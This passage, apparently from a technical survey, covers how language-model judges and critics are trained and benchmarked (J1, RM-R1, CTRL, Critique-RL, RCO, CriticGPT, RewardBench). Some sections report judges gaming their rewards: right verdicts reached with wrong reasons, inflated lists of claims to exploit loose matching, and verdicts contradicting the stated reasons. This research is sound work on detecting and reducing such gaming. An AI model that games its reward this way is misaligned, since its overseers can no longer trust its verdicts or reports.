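J1 and EvalPlanner both clearly beat the untrained model on most tests, and the difference between them is smaller. J1's 2.7-point lead on checkable answers is reliable because it was measured on 12,700 pairs. Its leads on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are about 12 and 8 pairs, and the reward for consistency may explain part of them. EvalPlanner is slightly ahead on RewardBench, even though Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep. The gap is wider among 8-billion-parameter judges, where J1 scored 59.8% on PPE as a whole, EvalPlanner 54.1% and the untrained model 55.5%.

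On the 10,200 pairs with real human votes (first row), reinforcement learning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Nearly all of its gain on PPE came from pairs where one answer is demonstrably right. The smaller J1 gained 3.9 points on human votes, so the training can help there, but the larger model may have had little left to learn about people's preferences from 22,000 synthetic pairs.

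RM-R1 also uses reinforcement learning, but it prescribes more of the reasoning. The judge first classifies the request as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, it writes a rubric, weights each criterion, justifies these choices, and compares the responses against the rubric. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and then checks both responses against its own solution. Auto-J's output format did not allow for this step. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the full ability of ordinary instruction-tuned models, so they put these models through the imitation stage first. They skipped that stage for models that already had long training in reasoning.

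The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar reward model, 77.7% for GPT-4o and 76.2% for the Self-Taught evaluator. It scored 91.8% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, where the previous best was 73%. It was trained from a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which probably accounts for much of the mathematics score. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter versions with the base models they were trained from. On RM-Bench mathematics, judge training raised the ordinary base from 60.0% to 63.3% and the reasoning base from 82.5% to 84.1%, so the choice of base made a much larger difference than the training. Judge training helped more on RewardBench, where the average over safety, mathematics and code rose by nine points for the ordinary base and four for the reasoning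 base.

JudgeLRM, another 2025 judge trained with reinforcement learning, fits the same pattern. In RM-R1's comparison, it scored 75.2% on RewardBench and 64.7% on RM-Bench, and had the lowest average of any judge listed. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version built on the newer Qwen3-8B reached 82.2% and 74.4%.

DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, had much more data: 1.27 million examples for imitation and then 237,000 for reinforcement learning. It scored 62.2% on PPE, or 65.2% when it wrote 32 judgments and another model helped combine them. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute J1's 69.6% partly to better training pairs. But the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama already scored 65.8%, so J1's lead over a 27-billion-parameter judge is weak evidence about the effect of the data. In the same table, DeepSeek-BTRM, a scalar reward model that also has 27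 billion parameters and is also listed with 237,000 training pairs, scored 67.5%, so DeepSeek-GRM wrote out its reasoning but did not outscore a model that outputs only a number.

### Training specialists and merging them

Checking a proof and deciding whether a refusal was justified call for different habits. Most developers train one judge on a mixture of such tasks, and Su and colleagues argue that the tasks then interfere with each other. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for domain $d$, the direction in which its loss rises fastest. One training step on the mixture changes the loss on domain $e$ by about

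$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_e \approx -\eta \sum_{d} \lambda_d \,(g_d \cdot g_e)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda_d$ is the weight of each domain, and the sum includes $e$ itself. Domain $e$'s own term lowers the loss, because $g_e \cdot g_e$ is a squared length and so cannot be negative. Another domain's term raises the loss whenever the two domains pull in opposing directions, because $g_d \cdot g_e$ is then negative.

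The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on one domain, then on two mixed together, then on three. These are its RewardBench scores:

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Adding training data from the other domains lowered the mathematics score by 3.8 points, and the safety score suffered until training included safety data. This interference was only partial, since training on mathematics alone raised the code score by 4.8 points, and the judge trained on three domains beat the untrained model in every domain.

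RM-OPD first uses GRPO to train one specialist each for mathematics, code and safety, then freezes them. A student model writes judgments of items from a mix of these domains, and the specialist for each item's domain assigns a probability to every token the student wrote. If the specialist gives a token probability $q$ and the student gives it $p$, the training signal for that token is $\log q - \log p$, with extreme values cut off. Suppose the student, partway through a critique of an algebra solution, gives "arithmetic" a probability of 0.5 as the next word, and the mathematics specialist gives it 0.05. The signal is −2.3, so training makes the student less likely to write "arithmetic" there. GRPO would have given every token in the judgment the same advantage.

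Mathematics judgments are long and made up 63% of all tokens, so the team rescaled the training signal to give each domain its intended share. Without this rescaling, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, while mathematics barely changed. The specialists also receive written criteria for their domain that the student does not, much as GPT-4 did when it wrote Auto-J's training data. The criteria added 1.7 points on average, and the judgments grew from about 3,500 tokens to 4,400.

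With the reasoning model as its base, RM-OPD beat the mixed-training judge by two to six points on each of the four main benchmarks. Su and colleagues also report that the student surpassed its teachers, but the averages were close, at 79.5% and 79.1%. With an ordinary Qwen model as the base, the specialists scored higher overall on all four benchmarks. Merging seems to recover most of what mixed training loses, but it requires three specialist runs before the student's training can start.

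### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The specialists in RM-OPD, like J1 and RM-R1, were still trained with a reward that depends only on the verdict and the format. Pan and colleagues point out that such a reward is zero at every token except the last, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserved credit. GRPO gives credit to all of them. The judge in the earlier battery example picked the right response but called a correct division wrong, and its critique would still have earned full reward.

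A correct verdict is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct answer in ordinary mathematics training. A model seldom solves an open mathematics problem by bad reasoning, but a judge choosing between two responses is right half the time by chance. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges gave flawed critiques with correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's main arguments with the human ones. Among correct verdicts, the share with a flawed critique was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model.

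Critiques that are true but trivial also count as flawed. In one example, a user wants to comfort a friend who has lost his job, and the person who compared two possible messages rejected the second because it plays down the friend's pain. Another published critique of two answers about the French Revolution calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure, but the human reviewer had found historical errors in the second.

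The team first tested whether a model could tell if a critique was sound when asked directly. On 49 critiques labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 27%. When the models instead compared the critique's core arguments with those of a human critique, their accuracy rose to 92% and 73%. The sample is small, but the improvement is large, and it explains why this line of work depends on human explanations.

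A finer measure comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. GPT-5 split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, and the team kept items with three to seven of them. A judge lists five reasons, and another model matches them to the human points, using each reason and each point at most once. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that the judge recovered:

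$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

$H_k$ is the list of human points for item $k$, and $S_k$ is the total score of the best matching, in which a partial match can earn part of a point.

The best of 19 recent models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency, which measures how well a judge's reasons match human reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for an app called Tips. Both models chose the right response. The reasons from o3 included that the other response broke the limit and never named the app, and they matched three of the four human reasons. The reasons from o3-mini were that the chosen response had the heading "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and labelled its options, and none of these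 matched a human reason.

The paper uses "deceptive alignment" to mean only a right verdict with wrong reasons, whereas elsewhere in AI safety the term refers to a model that hides its aims. A valid reason adds nothing to the score if the human reviewer did not write it down, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the judge's reasons were bad.

Training on verdicts alone makes the mismatch worse. In the same study, it lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, apparently because the judge had learned to pick a winner and then praise it. In *RIGHTDIFF*, the share of correct verdicts that lacked matching evidence similarly rose from 11.5% after imitation training to 21.6% after reinforcement learning on verdicts. Accuracy on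 RewardBench rose by 1.2 points over the same period, so the problem would not have been visible from that score alone.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

All three teams responded by adding the reasons to the reward, and all three pay nothing for good reasons when the verdict is wrong. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

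$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is average precision, which rises when the judge finds more of the reasons people gave and ranks them nearer the top of its list. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. It would be 0.50 if the matching reasons came first and second. A judge with the right verdict but no matching reasons gets zero.

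The second team's judge, RM-NLHF, still receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if its main arguments are similar enough to those in a human critique. Human critiques are expensive, so the team trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without them. The team has to update this model constantly because the judge's critiques change during training, and the predictions become less accurate without updates. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques did worse than rewarding verdicts alone.

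*RIGHTDIFF* makes the judge list the concrete differences between the responses, mark which ones matter, and turn those into a rubric before deciding. Its reward also multiplies a score for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's evidence matches reference evidence. A Qwen model produced the imitation data without access to the human label, and it wrote each rubric from the list of differences with the responses hidden. This makes it harder for the model to pick a favourite first and then justify it, as RM-R1's teacher could. But the Qwen model also produced the reference evidence, so *RIGHTDIFF* rewards agreement with another model's reasons, filtered by human verdicts.

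The next table compares judges that differ only in the reward.

| Judge | Test | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 14 billion | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 30 billion | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| *RIGHTDIFF*, 8 billion | RewardBench | 85.4% | 86.1% |
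| | RM-Bench | 71.8% | 76.1% |
| RM-NLHF, 7 billion | Average of seven tests | 61.6% | 63.4% |

The RM-NLHF figure of 63.4% is the mean of the paper's seven scores. The paper reports an average of 64.8%, which does not match those scores and would make the gain look nearly twice as large.

Every judge improved, and the labels in these tests record only which response is better, so the gains cannot come merely from learning to write in the style of the human explanations. Part of the benefit may come from extra information, since a list of four reasons contains much more information about a pair than a verdict with two possible values. The combined reward also helps when all 8 sampled judgments are right. Their advantages under a verdict reward are then zero, but the combined reward still separates them if their reasons differ in quality.

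Rationale consistency also rose, from 0.25 before training to 0.37 on HelpSteer3. On creative writing, where the reasons came from other reviewers, it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. That is much higher than the 0.17 after verdict-only training, but the training seems to have prevented a decline more than it taught a new skill.

The reward has to include the verdict. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewarded the reasons alone, the judge learned to list good reasons and then give a verdict that contradicted them. Multiplying the rewards for reasons and verdicts works better than adding them. In *RIGHTDIFF*, adding them left 10.2% of correct verdicts without matching evidence, against 5.1% for multiplying, because the judge could still get some reward for plausible comments when it picked the wrong winner. Judges also exploit loose matching rules. Without a limit on how many claims count,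 the *RIGHTDIFF* judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, which raised the chance that some would match.

Matching human reasons does not prove that the reasons produced the verdict, because a judge could decide first and then write what people usually say. Nor does it show that the critique is useful to anyone else. The RM-NLHF paper reports a small test of usefulness in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote responses using only the judge's critiques. On HumanEval+, a coding benchmark of 164 problems, 82.3% of the rewritten programs passed with critiques from the verdict-only judge and 87.2% passed with critiques from RM-NLHF, a difference of eight problems.

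## How are critics trained to give feedback that helps?

RM-NLHF tested whether its critiques helped another model repair programs, but only after training, so the test had no effect on the judge. A critic can also be trained on such a test. An actor reads the critique and revises its response, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is good, so nobody has to rate the critique itself.

### Response, critique, revision, check

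In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained CTRL, a critic for computer programs. In one example, the actor has to write a function that checks whether every odd index of a list holds an odd number. Its function also requires an even number at every even index, so it wrongly rejects the list [5, 1], where index 0 holds a 5. CTRL identifies the extra condition and advises checking only the odd indices. The actor then revises the function, and test cases show whether the new version works.

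Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the first response, $c$ the critique and $y'$ the revision. The check $R(x, y')$ gives 1 if the revision is correct and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the critic $\pi_\theta$ to maximise the average result:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y),\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{actor}}(\cdot \mid x, y, c)}\big[R(x, y')\big]$$

The actor stays fixed. The mistaken critique in the earlier battery example would probably receive none of this reward. A critic could also get the reward by writing a full solution for the actor to copy, but CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions.

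### Fixing wrong answers and breaking right ones

An actor that revises a correct answer may spoil it. Let $a$ be the actor's accuracy before revision, $b$ the share of right answers that revision breaks, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

$$\text{accuracy after revision} = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

If $b$ = 5% and $f$ = 20%, an actor that starts at 50% accuracy keeps 47.5 points and gains 10, so it rises to 57.5%. An actor that starts at 90% keeps 85.5 points and gains only 2, so it falls to 87.5%, because it has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to lose. Gains and losses balance at $a = f/(f+b)$, which is 80% here. If both rates stayed the same over many rounds of revision, every actor's accuracy would move towards 80%.

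Something close to this happened when GPT-4o, without special training, critiqued programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model. Qwen2.5-Coder started at 77.8% accuracy on MBPP+, a benchmark of basic Python problems. With GPT-4o's critiques, it fixed 17% of its wrong programs and broke 5.4% of its right ones. These rates are converted from the figures of Xie and colleagues, who report fixes and breaks as shares of all programs. At these rates, fixes and breaks cancel out when the starting accuracy is 76%. Qwen2.5-Coder started just above that, and its accuracy slipped to 77.5%.

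### CTRL: critiques rewarded by test cases

CTRL and its actor both started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The training data came from TACO, a collection of 26,443 competitive programming problems with test cases. The team removed malformed problems and 47 that overlapped with the benchmarks, which left 18,820. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a judgment of "correct" or "incorrect".

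An untrained critic's feedback rarely leads to a successful revision, so at first the reward would give it little to learn from. The team therefore began with imitation, running each program on its tests and giving the model a hint based on the result, such as an input on which the program failed, along with the expected and actual outputs. The model wrote a critique using the hint, then learned to write the same critique without it. In the second stage, the critic wrote 8 critiques of each program, and the actor made one revision for each. Training used GRPO, the group-relative method described earlier, with a reward of 1 if the revision passed every test.

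The table shows one round of revision on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The middle columns again show the published figures converted into shares of the wrong and right programs.

| Source of the critique | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | – | – | 7.9% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.5% | 23% | 8.4% |
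| CTRL after imitation only | 3.8% | 38% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 26% | 10.7% |
| CTRL after both stages | 5.1% | 11% | 11.8% |

CTRL and GPT-4o led the actor to fix about the same share of wrong programs, but CTRL scored higher because its critiques led the actor to break fewer correct ones. The breakage figures are rough, since the actor started each of the five runs with only about 13 correct programs on the benchmark's 165 problems. Training let CTRL reach 11.8% without seeing any test results, the same score the untrained model reached when it could study the results before writing its critique.

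CTRL trained its critic on single revisions, but the critic also helped over several rounds. After five rounds, accuracy on CodeContests reached 16.2%, about double the starting accuracy, compared with 12.5% after five rounds with GPT-4o's critiques. The gains were much smaller on easier problems. Five rounds raised accuracy from 30.5% to 33.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.7% on MBPP+.

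The revised programs also tended to run more slowly. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of them exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% of the originals. One published critique suggests a reason. The task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The original program counted the two kinds separately and added the totals, so it counted some substrings twice. CTRL identified the overlap but recommended checking every substring with nested loops. That gives the right count but takes far longer on a long string than subtracting the overlap.

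### Why revision alone is a weak teacher

A critic needs to recognise whether a response is wrong and explain how to improve it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that a reward for revision improves the second ability much more than the first. They trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three versions of the reward:

- The first pays 1 if the revision is correct.
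- The second subtracts 1 from that if the original response was already correct.
- The third pays 1 for fixing a wrong response, 0.2 for keeping a right one right, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious, so the actor turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but got little better at fixing wrong answers. As expected, these rewards had similar effects, because the critic cannot change the original response and subtracting that response's score never changes which critique is best. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but still spoiled too many right ones.

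A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an objection leads the actor to fix a wrong response 20% of the time and to spoil a right one 50% of the time, while approval changes nothing. If the response is wrong with probability $p$, then under the first reward an objection has an expected gain of $0.2p$ and an expected loss of $0.5(1-p)$. Objecting therefore raises the expected reward only when $p$ is above 71%. Under the third reward, the penalty for spoiling a right response is only 0.2, so objecting raises the expected reward once $p$ is above 33%.

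Each reward therefore affects how readily the critic objects, but does little to teach it which responses are wrong. Xi and colleagues saw this pattern during training, when the critic got better at judging either right responses or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind. A critic that recognised every error would score higher under any of the three rewards, but the critic being trained learns about its mistakes only through an actor that may ignore good advice or recover from bad advice.

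Critique-RL adds a direct reward for judging the original response. In the first stage, $r_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the critic correctly calls the response right or wrong, and the actor's revision plays no part. The second stage adds a reward for a correct revision and keeps the first reward at a lower weight:

$$r = r_{\text{revision}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{judge}}$$

Penalizing the critic for moving away from its first-stage version also helps preserve what it learned in that stage. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, similarly gives its critic one reward for scoring a draft accurately and another when its feedback improves the revision.

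Xi and colleagues trained on three mathematics datasets: GSM8K, the harder MATH, and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the critic to imitate 6,000 critiques written by a small Qwen model. They also trained the actor to follow critiques using 12,000 example revisions, then froze it. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that reward only the outcome of revision, and the team retrained both on the same tasks.

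| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Responses judged correctly (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| Retroformer | 52.3% | 80.8% | 63.4% | 68.0% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.3% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.7% | 85.2% |

The average gain over the actor alone was nine points, nearly all of it from MATH and GSM8K. On AQuA, Critique-RL beat CTRL by two questions out of 254. The largest difference between the methods is in the last column, which measures the ability that Critique-RL rewards directly.

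Dividing the training into two stages made only a small difference. With 3-billion-parameter models on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 47.3% when the first stage was kept but the judging reward and penalty were dropped from the second. CTRL reached 46.1%. Most of the benefit thus remained as long as the critic received some direct reward for its judgments.

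Critique-RL improved the critic's advice as well as its judging. In a separate test, the team told the system which responses were wrong, so the critic only had to give useful advice. Critique-RL still did better than the other methods, which suggests that learning to recognise errors also helped it explain them.

### RCO: critiques rewarded by preferred revisions

CTRL and Critique-RL need a test or a known answer to check each revision, which a summary or a conversation doesn't have. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used another language model as the checker. Their method, RCO, scores a critique by its utility, the share of revisions that the checker prefers to the original response:

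$$\text{CU}(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s(y'_j, y)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the checker prefers revision $y'_j$, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 if it prefers the original. The actor generated five revisions for each critique, and Qwen-2.5-72B compared each revision with the original in both orders to reduce position bias.

The training set covered dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. Four LLaMA models wrote 8,000 responses, and each critic wrote four critiques of every response. Five revisions per critique and two comparisons per revision gave 320,000 comparisons to train one critic.

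RCO then adjusts the critic $p_\theta$ relative to its starting version $p$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(c_i \mid x,y)}{p(c_i \mid x,y)} + \log Z - \frac{\text{CU}(c_i)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of critiques of one response and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\text{CU}(c_i)/\beta}$ over them. Suppose four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $\log Z$ is 0.54, and the loss is lowest when the first critique becomes $e^{0.36}$, or 1.43, times as likely as before and the last becomes 0.64 times as likely. DPO would record only that the first critique beat the last, but this loss also takes account of how large the difference was.

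The most useful control is a critic trained with DPO on preferences between critiques. Qwen-2.5-72B generated these preferences by choosing the better of two critiques without seeing any revision. The table gives average utility on 2,500 new prompts for the same five tasks, with GPT-4 as the checker.

| Starting model | Before training | Trained on preferred critiques | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
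| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |
| Auto-J | 69.7% | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6% | 73.8% | 78.8% |

When the actors were simply asked to revise their responses, without any critique, GPT-4 preferred the revisions 72.6% of the time. It preferred revisions guided by Auto-J's original critiques slightly less often, even though human graders in Auto-J's own tests had preferred its critiques to those of every rival.

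GPT-4's preferences may partly reflect length or presentation, but RCO also did well on tasks where answers can be checked. On GSM8K, the actors averaged 42.1% before revision and 54.4% after revising on their own. With critiques from LLaMA-3-8B, they averaged 58.1% before the critic was trained with RCO and 71.0% after. On MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, training the same critic with RCO raised the actors' score from 39.3% to 41.1%.

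People also compared critiques and revisions for 200 responses. Against the critic trained on preferred critiques, RCO's critiques won 38% of comparisons and lost 29.5%, while revisions based on them won 47.5% and lost 27%. Against the much larger LLaMA-3-70B, RCO's lead was larger for critiques (50.5 points) than for revisions (19.5 points). Readers' preferences between critiques are therefore a poor guide to the quality of the revisions. According to Yu and colleagues, training on preferred critiques produced thorough analysis but vague suggestions, while RCO produced steps that the actor could follow.

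### Did the critique cause the improvement?

Actors often improve their responses without a critique, so a good revision may not be a result of the critic's feedback. Comparing several critiques of the same response removes part of this problem, because the actor and starting point are the same for each. But an empty critique can still receive a high reward if the actor happens to revise well.

The actor also affects how useful a critique looks. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) varied the critic and the actor separately on writing tasks. A judge model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the actor's revisions improved little on average. Given identical critiques, larger actors followed them more closely and improved more than smaller ones.

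Kim and colleagues train critics with a reward called TAIScore. A judge model reads the instruction, response, critique and revision together. It rates whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether that weakness improved, and whether the result still fits the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way beat an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters, as well as critics trained only on the quality of the revision or only on the quality of the critique. They also trained the critic and actor in turns, so that the critic could adapt as the actor improved. This raised an 8-billion-parameter actor's score on WritingBench from 72.3 to 76.7.

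TAIScore gives less credit for lucky revisions, but it relies on a model's judgment about cause and effect, which is weaker evidence than a passed test. *ReCrit* (2026) uses a stricter method that works where answers can be checked. It trains the model that revises its answers to science questions, with separate rewards for fixing a wrong answer, keeping a right one, leaving an error in place and abandoning a right answer after criticism.

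### When the reader is a person

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT quotes passages from an answer and comments on the problems in each. The contractors' ratings become training data for ChatGPT, so training may reward an error that a contractor misses.

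To make most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then compared three model-written critiques with their own description. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it included trivial complaints or nonexistent bugs, and how concise it was. They also gave each critique an overall rating.

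CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning to score well on a reward model that predicted the overall ratings. Its reward therefore depended on readers' opinions of a critique, whereas CTRL's depended on what the reader did with it. The inserted bugs made those opinions better informed. When contractors compared critiques of ordinary code with no known bug, they often disagreed, and critics trained only on such comparisons did much worse in automated tests.

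CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. This fell to 63% on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a person had already found. The 63% figure is probably the better guide to normal use, since inserted bugs resemble the training data.

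CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than people did. In one task, a function was supposed to open files only from the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the path started with those characters, so it would also accept a directory called "/safedir2". CriticGPT found this security hole, but it also criticized the function for being unable to write to files, although the task didn't require writing.

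A longer list of complaints catches more real bugs and includes more false ones. To control the balance, the team had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

A higher $\lambda$ selects longer critiques that miss fewer problems but contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

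Contractors also worked in teams with CriticGPT, starting from its critique and editing it. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and contained fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs than CriticGPT's. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to unassisted ones 60% of the time, about the same rate as for CriticGPT alone. Adding a person therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

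One experiment directly measured whether critiques improved readers' decisions. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs for a hard competition problem passed its tests, and they could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The team had sampled many programs to find a correct one but used only one critique per program. They suspected that the critic had too little computation to find such subtle errors.

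Critiques can mislead people as well as models. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading critiques that described invented problems. In the earlier calculation, such mistakes would count towards $b$, the share of right answers changed to wrong ones.

OpenAI's later code reviewer gives more weight to false alarms. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, and its designers want it to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

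$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10, a warning about a bug that would otherwise waste an hour is worth making if it is more than 21% likely to be right. For a bug that would waste only 10 minutes, the warning must be more than 75% likely to be right. When the reviewer was used at OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, though some of the comments they acted on may have been wrong.

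## How are verdicts and critiques tested?

OpenAI had its code reviewer in daily use, so it could count how often programmers changed their code after a comment. Most teams have no such users, so they test judges and critics on fixed collections of responses. Some tests count only correct verdicts, while others measure whether a critique is accurate and complete, or whether it leads to a better answer.

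### Picking the better response

Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as better. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the response labelled as better, so guessing scores 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, counts 2,985 prompts in RewardBench across four groups (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Many pairs come from older chatbot benchmarks, with labels that people checked by hand. The set also includes adversarial pairs, pairs of correct and buggy programs, and safety pairs that test whether the judge can tell when a response should have refused.

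The same paper found that RewardBench scores can mislead developers choosing an evaluator for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to write responses that the evaluator scores highly. Among the best evaluators, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse models.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected new prompts from people instead of reusing those from other benchmarks. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,865 items in six groups: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. In every group except ties, each item has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The ties group has questions with several correct answers.

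Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but much of that drop could come from the format, which requires the good response to beat three bad ones instead of one. If a judge prefers the good response to any single bad one 90% of the time and the three comparisons are independent, the good response beats all three in 0.9³, or 73%, of items, a drop of 17 points. In practice, a judge that undervalues a good response will often rank several bad ones above it, so the format probably accounts for less than 17 points and harder prompts for the rest.

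Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores closely track performance in actual use. The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025) adds that, in RLHF, a highly ranked evaluator can still give poor results if it comes from a different model family than the model being trained.

*JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a judge prefers a correct response to an incorrect one, regardless of style. It has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and judges see each pair in both orders. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), strong models such as GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing when the benchmark appeared, and scalar reward models scored 59–64%. Because the answers can be checked, a judge can do well by solving the problems. The test therefore shows little about how well a judge evaluates responses to requests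 with no single right answer, such as a letter of condolence. It is also small, so a score near 80% has a margin of error of about four points either way.

None of these three benchmarks scores the critique. In the earlier battery example, the judge chose the right response but invented an arithmetic error in the other one. It would still get full marks on all three.

### Trained judges and prompted models in 2026

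Trained judges once had a clear lead over prompted models on RewardBench. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reproduces older results in which a trained 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored 92.7%, ahead of Gemini 1.5 at 86.8% and GPT-4o at 86.7%, both only prompted. The best prompted models had passed 92.7% by June 2026, when the results in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) were published. The table compares three of them with trained judges, whose scores come from other papers.

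| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompted | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompted | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 93.2% | 83.8% |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 30 billion | Trained | – | 82.0% |
| J1, 70 billion | Trained | 93.3% | 60.0% |
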